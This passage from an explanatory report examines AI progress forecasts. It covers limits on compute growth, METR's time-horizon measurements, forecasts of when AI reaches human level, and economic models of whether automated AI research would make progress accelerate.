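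The step from effective compute to human jobs is weaker. A scaling law predicts loss, but it doesn't show how many orders of magnitude of effective compute separate a student from a researcher. The school comparison rests on only three models and mostly on exam-style questions. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that GPT-4 could use only a few hundred tokens of reasoning effectively, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. A person who could concentrate for only a few minutes might pass many exams but could not do a research job.

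As a rough check, if the relationship Whitfill and colleagues found holds, 100,000 times more effective compute would make the time horizon about 190 times longer. A model that can do five-minute tasks would then manage tasks of about 16 hours, but research projects often last months. Unhobbling could lengthen the time horizon further, though Aschenbrenner had no reliable way to convert its effect into orders of magnitude.

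His deadline is still a year away, and the results so far don't fit a single human level. Genewein and colleagues list AI achievements such as converting a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and proving that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Few researchers or engineers could match either, yet AI companies still need human researchers. The forecast predicted the direction and speed of progress much better than sceptics expected in 2024, but we can't tell from effective compute alone when the last parts of a researcher's job will become automatable.

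### What could slow scaling

Leading developers have increased their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, when it used roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of it. If two companies start with a fifth of the total between them and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

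Compute is already in short supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record spending. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent from the start of 2026 to May, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly, at 63 per cent of component costs, up from 52 per cent in early 2024.

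Electricity and construction also limit compute growth. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, or longer if local opposition delays permits or forces the company to find another site. A year's delay is a serious setback for a developer that wants to quadruple its compute annually, although companies can reduce this risk by spreading projects over several regions. So far construction has kept up at the largest sites, where the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

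Money may become the tighter constraint. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows investment by the largest cloud companies rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026, with a consensus forecast of $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If spending levelled off like that and performance per dollar kept rising by 49 per cent a year, each year's new chips would add only about 1.5 times as much computing power as the previous year's, compared with 2.5 times at present. But the forecast could easily be too low. The Next Web (2026) reported that analysts had raised their consensus for 2026 from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

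The companies also have to pay for this growth. Investment at Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle has been growing by about 70 per cent a year, and their operating cash flow by 23 per cent. On those trends, investment would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth in the longer run would require total investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth, which would also increase the revenue available for chips.

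Developers have also increased compute by training models for longer, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and algorithms arrive in the meantime. On the current trend, the longest runs will reach that limit around 2027. Developers would then need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

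Training text is scarce too. Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a large public copy of the web contains about 30 trillion after simple duplicates are removed. Aschenbrenner cites research in which repeating text more than about 16 times brought almost no benefit. Reinforcement learning and text written by other models have eased the shortage, especially in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the results. Both methods are harder to use where answers are hard to check.

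None of these limits would stop progress outright. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and companies could train new models on the chips they already had.

### Capability if compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues estimate what a slowdown would do to time horizons. In their model, more training compute and better algorithms both lengthen the horizon, and better algorithms come from experiments that also need compute. A slowdown therefore does damage twice. Over time, efficiency grows in proportion to the growth of experiment compute, which leads to a simple result:

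growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

For example, between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months. If compute had been quadrupling every year and slowed to doubling every year, the time horizon would double only every 14 months. If compute stopped growing, improvement would gradually fade. This is much more pessimistic than the 2.3-year calculation above, which assumed that efficiency would keep tripling regardless of compute.

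The researchers applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, which imply slower growth in compute from about 2028. If the earlier trend continued, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability by 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed most because AI would reach the easier ones before growth slowed. If each increase in compute also brings smaller gains, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data suggests, the delays get longer. AI would then reach 50 per cent reliability on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

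These dates depend heavily on the assumption that experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms. When the researchers added human labour, halving the growth of compute slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50, so ordinary hiring makes little difference. Automated researchers could make a much bigger difference, but the model assumes that a software-only explosion won't happen. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which METR introduced the time horizon, predicts that extra investment in algorithms will partly make up for scarcer compute, and that AI research will be substantially automated once time horizons reach tens of hours. If that automation speeds up algorithmic progress enough before compute growth slows, the long delays in the forecast may not happen.

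## Forecasts of when human-level AI arrives

Recent forecasts of human-level AI range from 2027 to the middle of the century and beyond. Forecasters disagree about the pace of progress, but they are also predicting different events, so a date means little unless the event is specified. Some mean AI that can replace programmers, while others mean AI that can do every job. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for AI that can do all tasks and 2116 for AI that can fully automate all occupations, even though an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks.

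### Compute and the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known forecast based on compute. She predicted the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute training such a system would take with 2020 methods, how fast better algorithms would reduce that amount, and how much compute developers could afford each year. The forecast date is the year when developers can first afford the compute they need.

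The first estimate was the hardest. Cotra used biology as a guide, so the method is called "biological anchors". If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and takes about 10^9 seconds (32 years) to reach full ability, it performs about 10^24 operations in that time. All the brains in evolutionary history may have performed about 10^41. Cotra spread her probability over several anchors in this range and arrived at a median of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

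The lifetime figure on its own was too low. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as much compute, yet Grok 4 fell short of doing nearly all intellectual work. Cotra also underestimated algorithmic progress, which made her projected compute requirements too high. She expected the requirement to halve every two to three years, which reduces it about fivefold in six years. At a threefold gain per year, which now looks like a low estimate, it falls about 700-fold over the same period. Cotra has since joined METR, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she states her forecasts in terms of time horizons instead.

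### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks, and records how long their successful attempts take. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the length of the task:

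chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^*s*)

The system has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task as long as its horizon. The constant *s* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *s* is ½, the chance reaches 80 per cent only when tasks are one-sixteenth as long as the horizon. This is close to what happens in practice. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by the writer Benjamin Todd, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of 14 hours at 50 per cent reliability and one hour at 80 per cent.

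A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them, which is usually several times less than a person would take. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

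### Extrapolating the trend

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and extrapolated that trend. At that rate, agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks within two to four years. METR revised the task set in January 2026, and the trend since 2024 was much steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revision, estimates the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, which means task length grows about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the older rate.

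Suppose that the best model in March 2026 had a horizon of 16 hours, which is about as far as METR's old task set could measure reliably. A working month is about 167 hours. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4

That takes about a year, until March 2027, if the doubling time is 105 days, and two years if it is seven months.

METR's newest measurements, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), provide a later starting point. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. Going from 40 hours to 167, a working month, takes 2.1 doublings, so models would reach the one-month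 horizon around the middle of 2027 at the fast rate and in early 2028 at the slow one. Chan and colleagues cite extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

These dates depend on which rate continues. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast rate is temporary because developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly only while it used a small part of their training compute. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. As of November 2026, the 50 per cent horizon showed no sign of one.

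Others expect the trend to get steeper. Todd reports a common argument that an AI which has learned to plan and correct its own mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A reader of his essay replied that people don't work like this, since a junior programmer who can finish a multi-week feature still can't lead a project with a million lines of code. There is very little evidence on this point, but according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this one assumption in a leading forecasting model moves the date for automated programming from 2028 to 2049.

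### Errors in the measure

Long horizons are hard to measure because METR has few long tasks and hasn't timed people on most of them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest. After METR corrected an error in its method, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or a year of progress at the fast rate. METR's David Rein has called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI.

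Such errors affect forecasts less than they seem to, because horizons grow quickly. If every measured horizon is twice the true value, the one-month horizon arrives one doubling later than forecast, a delay of 3.5 to 7 months.

Another problem is that multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that it does. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the earlier growth was less impressive than it seemed. But this can't explain the recent pace, because the recent growth was all above 30 minutes. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best measured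 horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 12 hours, or 2.4 doublings in six months. Even at the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, the doubling time would be about five months.

### Why a one-month horizon is not human-level AI

METR's tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, have clear instructions, and can be scored by a computer. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

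The human completion times also come from people unfamiliar with the project. A contractor who has never seen a codebase may need two hours for a repair that its regular maintainer makes much faster, so an eight-hour horizon corresponds to less than eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Much of that employee's value comes from knowing colleagues, past decisions and unwritten rules.

Automatic scoring also misses some failures. In an experiment described in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests, and would have rejected about half. A 50 per cent success rate is also too low for most jobs. With *s* at ½, a model that succeeds half the time on 167-hour tasks would reach 80 per cent reliability only on tasks of about ten hours.

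In its November update, METR tested judgement more directly by asking models to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of its own researchers' work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. This matters for an intelligence explosion because AI research includes choosing which problems to work on, and no computer can quickly check whether the choice was right.

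### AI 2027 and its revisions

Scenario forecasts give dates for a sequence of events. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at the leading company in early 2027, then research, and is far beyond human ability by the end of the year.

Newspapers often treated AI 2027 as a firm prediction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says the group was never confident about 2027 and had chosen it as the single most likely year, which was earlier than its members' median forecasts. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer, for instance, was 2030.

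The group later defined a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, mostly because it assumed a smaller speedup from partly automated research. By spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

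In August 2026, AI Futures Project added a forecasting method that doesn't need time horizons. It starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts Automated Coder in spring 2028. Anthropic's employees had estimated their own uplift at 4. Starting from that figure, with a doubling time of 3.5 months, Automated Coder would arrive in nine months.

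Kokotajlo acknowledges that employees probably overestimate their uplift. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised a more basic objection, that faster programmers are not evidence that AI can work without programmers. The reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift shows how close AI is to doing all of it. This is reasonable for routine coding, but the last few tasks could take much longer to automate than the trend implies.

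The newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), covers research as well as coding. It defines a Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. On 10 November all the group's forecasters expected this to happen in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. In August Kokotajlo had given it a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029, and Brendan Halstead had given Automated Coder, an easier milestone, only a 60 per cent chance by January 2030.

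The forecast changed this much in three months mainly because of METR's new estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and a speedup of only 1.3 times would give much less reason to expect the milestone in 2027. The milestone is also weaker than full automation of AI research, because a company that preferred AI alone to people alone might still make faster progress with both.

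In February 2026, METR published a simpler model, with 8 parameters compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. It predicts a later date, with AI doing 99 per cent of AI R&D around 2032. The model came out before the autumn's evidence of faster progress.

### Surveys, panels and insiders

Larger groups of experts give much later dates. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports a median expert forecast that AGI will exist by 2050. The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. More than half of the panel must also agree that AGI exists before it counts. This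 standard is well above "about as well as skilled people", and experts who expect their colleagues to be slow to agree have a reason to give a later date.

The median forecast for the arrival of AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was February 2033 on 4 September 2026, according to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog.

People inside AI companies mostly expect AI to automate their own field sooner. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60 per cent chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. He also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, with OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They give no probability but argue that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation of AI research within the next few years. Insiders see unreleased models and know how their colleagues use them,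 but they also have a commercial interest in bold predictions and work in the occupation where AI helps most.

| Forecast | Date made | Event | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Jack Clark | 2026 | AI can build its own successor | 60% by end of 2028 |
| Todd | Spring 2026 | Something like AGI, and an intelligence explosion | 3–4 years if trends continue |
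| AI Futures Project (Halstead) | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 |
| METR | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI R&D | About 2032 |
| Metaculus | September 2026 | AGI | Median February 2033 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | AI can do all tasks | Median 2047 |
| LEAP experts | Eighth round | AGI, by agreement of the panel | Median by 2050 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | Median about 2050 |

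Nearly all the early forecasts are for when AI will automate programming or AI research, while the late ones are for when AI will be able to do everything. Only the first is needed for an intelligence explosion to begin. But the forecasters also differ, since those who give early dates spend most of their time studying AI progress or building AI.

### How past forecasts have fared

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Developments they expected to take six months usually took six to eighteen.

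Todd also underestimated how fast AI would improve. He had expected it to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. It reached 94 per cent in September 2026. He attributes his early mistakes to assuming that progress might fall back to its rate before 2024, and to misreading benchmark scores, on which a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20.

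The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given such a result only a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

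Forecasts of time horizons have also been too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. GPT-6 Astra reached a working week by November, at the top of that range. Most forecasters on the LEAP panel expected the 80 per cent horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. *AI 2027*, which many people had dismissed as extreme, did comparatively well. By the AI Futures Project's own grading, events have moved at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, though the scenario wrongly predicted that China would pool its AI companies into a national project by mid-2026.

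Although other forecasts were too slow, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median predictions for 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected a FrontierMath score of 40 per cent, for example, and the result was 40.7 per cent. The large errors were in longer-range forecasts and in forecasts for 2026, when progress was rapid.

Most of these surprises were in mathematics and programming, where a computer or an expert can check an answer and reinforcement learning works best. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The record is therefore a good reason to expect automated programming sooner, but a weaker reason to expect AI that can do nearly all intellectual work sooner.

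## Returns to research when AI does the research

If AI becomes able to do all the work of an AI researcher, whether progress then accelerates depends on whether automation multiplies research effort and whether the extra effort outweighs diminishing returns. There is good reason to expect a very large increase in effort. Whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards is much less certain, because that depends on two numbers that researchers have barely managed to measure.

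### How many researchers the chips could run

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million automated researchers, dividing 10^13 tokens a day by 5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day. This assumes that expert-level AI needs about as much compute to run as today's systems. It could easily need more, since larger models use more compute for each token and harder problems take more tokens. The estimate also gives research all of OpenAI's capacity, most of which would otherwise be available to customers. But leading AI companies employ thousands of people, so the estimate would have to be several thousand times too high before the automated workforce was no larger than the human one. If research received a tenth of the capacity and each automated researcher needed 100 times as much compute, the company would still have 20,000 of them.

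The AI workforce would also grow without any new chips. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a model of a given ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. Part of the fall comes from better hardware, but much comes from software. If better software alone cut the price 9-fold a year, the same chips could run 100 times as many copies after about two years.

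If a company increased its number of researchers 10,000-fold, from 2,000 to 20 million, its research would probably not go 10,000 times faster. Economists model the reasons with a standard equation.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas. Applied to AI software, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is the quality of the software, for example its algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and *E* is research effort. A constant that sets the units is left out. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

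growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each time software quality doubles, the same researchers can improve it half as fast in percentage terms. Ord calls this the "fishing-out effect".

The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, progress becomes only 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. A 10,000-fold increase in effort would therefore speed up progress 10,000-fold if λ were 1, 100-fold if it were 0.5 and 40-fold if it were 0.4, provided the researchers had enough compute for their experiments.

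With a fixed human staff, *E* stays the same, so growth slows down whenever β is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of past software progress, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, which find that better software does not sustain its own acceleration without some further feedback. Full automation could provide that feedback, because research effort then depends on the software. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to run an automated researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. So

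E = k × A

where *k* is a constant that depends on the stock of chips. Putting this into the growth rate gives

growth rate = (k × A)^λ ÷ A^β = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of *A* now has two effects. The larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the harder problems divide it by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if

r = λ ÷ β > 1

This ratio is the returns to research effort. When effort grows steadily, *r* is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of effort. The table shows what happens after full automation if λ is 1 and software quality takes 4.5 months to double the first time:

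| β | r | Length of successive doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 4.5, 6.4, 9.0, 12.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 4.5, 3.8, 3.2, 2.7 |

The step from *A* to *E* is exact only if better software lets models run on less compute. If it makes them more capable instead, the company gets better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

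Papers use *r* for two different quantities. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on *A* in the equation for dA/dt, which is 1 + λ − β, while others use it for the ratio λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β and exceed 1 when λ is larger, so either one shows whether growth accelerates, but their values usually differ otherwise. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.32, the ratio is 1.25 and Ord's exponent is 1.08. From here on, *r* means the ratio.

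Automation can matter even if *r* is below 1. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so *r* is 0.5, and that automation multiplies research effort 10,000-fold overnight. Progress starts at 100 times its old pace and then slows down. If software quality used to double every 4.5 months, it becomes 1,000 times better in about four months, which would have taken almost four years before. After 13 months it is 10,000 times better, and progress has slowed to its original pace. Chan and colleagues regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-only explosion, but in this example a large enough jump in effort produces years of progress in months without it. The example is extreme, because companies are automating research gradually and experiments need compute. But in general, *r* determines whether acceleration lasts, while the size of the initial jump depends on the workforce and on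 λ.

### Estimates of r

Evidence from outside AI points to strongly diminishing returns. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed more and more research to keep improving at the same rate. For the whole US economy, they estimated β at about 3.1, assuming λ is 1, which makes *r* about 0.32. Each time productivity doubled, maintaining the same growth rate would then require almost nine times as much research.

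*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) re-analysed these data and got a similar *r* of about 0.25, but found surprisingly weak evidence that research effort had affected productivity at all. Productivity and the number of researchers had both risen so steadily that 67 years of data were worth only about three observations for telling λ and β apart. A statistical test could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers made no difference. The finding that ideas get harder to find may well be right, but it depends on assuming that research drives productivity.

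Software seems to have higher returns. Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for five areas of software:

| Area | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (the program Stockfish) | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

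Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength between 2013 and 2024 and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. It is the only area in the table with a central estimate below 1. For each of the other areas, the researchers had only one average rate of progress, which they compared with growth in the number of people publishing papers on the subject. In computer vision, for example, software efficiency doubled every 9 months, and their figures imply that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. Dividing 13 by 9 gives an *r* of about 1.45, almost the same as the result of their more careful method.

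This simple division can be badly wrong. For chess it gives 2.4, about three times the estimate from the full data. It is reliable only when effort and software have both grown at steady rates for long enough, and we can't tell from one average rate whether they have. The figure for SAT solvers is even less reliable, because it combines a remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware with the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years.

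Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later applied the same method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The first two include values below 1, and the third only just excludes them. The central estimates favour acceleration, but the data are also compatible with progress from automated research gradually slowing.

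### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. The next doubling therefore takes only 76 per cent as long.
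3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 times, or about 8.5 times.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how quickly training efficiency doubles today. The next ones take 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2.0 months and so on.
5. Nine doublings, which is slightly more than necessary, take about 17 months in total.

By then a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

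The result depends directly on the length of the first doubling. A doubling time of 4.5 months means efficiency grows about sixfold a year, near the middle of current estimates. If efficiency only triples each year, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the tenfold pace arrives after about 29 months.

The calculation starts from today's pace, which is probably too slow, because a company that had just gained millions of automated researchers would probably already be moving faster. But it also keeps *r* constant and leaves out every bottleneck, which makes the projected progress faster. The equation can't hold for long after progress reaches the tenfold pace, because the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 19 months, only two months after that point. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational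 limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

### Crowding and the speed of acceleration

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so each researcher would become more productive as the field grew. This is possible in a small field where people learn from one another, but most evidence suggests the opposite. Ord gives 1 as the upper limit for λ in Jones's model. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists studies of national economies and patents with estimates from 0.1 to 0.85, and Erdil and colleagues' chess data give 0.39.

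The high value probably comes from the method. Researchers who have only one average rate of progress must start with a guess about λ and β, then adjust it to fit the data. Erdil and colleagues started with very wide distributions centred on 1 for both exponents. One growth rate constrains the ratio of λ to β but barely constrains either exponent separately, so the method can fit a ratio above 1 by raising λ. For computer vision, the estimate of λ was 1.41, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.29 to 6.02.

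This uncertainty matters because the ratio determines only whether progress accelerates. The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference, λ − β. The economic model *GATE* (2025), which simulates the automation of work by AI, shows how much this can change the outcome. It takes an *r* of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues' work but sets λ at 0.4, which makes β 0.32 and the difference only 0.08. The table repeats the calculation for several pairs of values, always with a first doubling of 4.5 months:

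| λ | β | r | Improvement in software needed for a tenfold pace | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | About 400-fold | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | About 4,000-fold | 23 months |
| 0.40 | 0.29 | 1.38 | About 1 billion-fold | 4.6 years |
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.25 | About 3 trillion-fold | 6.3 years |

The first three rows have almost the same *r*, but the time more than triples across them. The improvement needed matters even more, because nobody knows whether software can become a billion times more efficient on the same chips. If it can't, the acceleration would end long before progress reached ten times its present pace. If λ is 1, the highest value consistent with the usual view of crowding, progress reaches the tenfold pace only six months later than Chan and colleagues calculate. If λ is 0.4, close to the value for chess, the gradual acceleration would be too weak to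 count as an explosion, so any explosion would have to come from the initial jump in the workforce.

### Software gains that depended on compute

Past estimates of *r* are probably too high because they come from a period when compute was growing very quickly. Researchers can't observe software quality directly, so they usually measure how much AI improved, subtract the improvement they expect from extra compute, and attribute the rest to software. This works only if a better algorithm is equally useful at every scale.

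Many algorithms help more in larger training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in large runs than in small ones. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's team estimated that pretraining efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Some of the apparent progress in software therefore needed larger training runs to have its full effect.

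Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which

capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

and *T* is training compute. Suppose that both start at 100, so capability is 10,000. If both rise to 1,000, capability rises to 1 million, and a researcher who knows only the usual formula will attribute much of the gain to software. But if *T* stays at 100, raising *A* to 1,000 achieves nothing. Real algorithms are less extreme, but a laboratory that automated its research and stopped adding chips would probably get less from each new idea than past data suggest.

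### Counting research effort

The number of authors is a poor measure of research effort because it treats all authors alike and leaves out people whose ideas come from neighbouring fields. Estimates of *r* based on it can therefore be too high or too low. Suppose software efficiency doubles every 9 months. If the number of contributors doubles every 13 months, *r* is about 1.4. If a wider group contributes and its size doubles only every 24 months, *r* is about 2.7. If the number of contributors actually doubles every 8 months, perhaps because company laboratories are growing faster than the published literature, *r* is about 0.9.

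Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Researchers may move into a field because it is progressing rapidly, so growth in their number can be a result of progress as well as a cause. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this even in chess.

Cunningham and colleagues measure effort in a different way, from what AI companies use for research. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips about threefold, so they assume that total research effort triples annually. They take the growth of algorithmic efficiency to be threefold as well. If both rates are steady, the return to research is one growth rate divided by the other, in logarithms:

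r = ln(3) ÷ ln(3) = 1

This is exactly the threshold, so modest changes in the inputs decide the answer. Uncertainty about the rate of software progress is enough on its own to put *r* on either side. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, *r* is 0.83. If it grows sixfold, as Chan and colleagues' first doubling implies, *r* is 1.6, and if it grows tenfold, *r* is 2.1.

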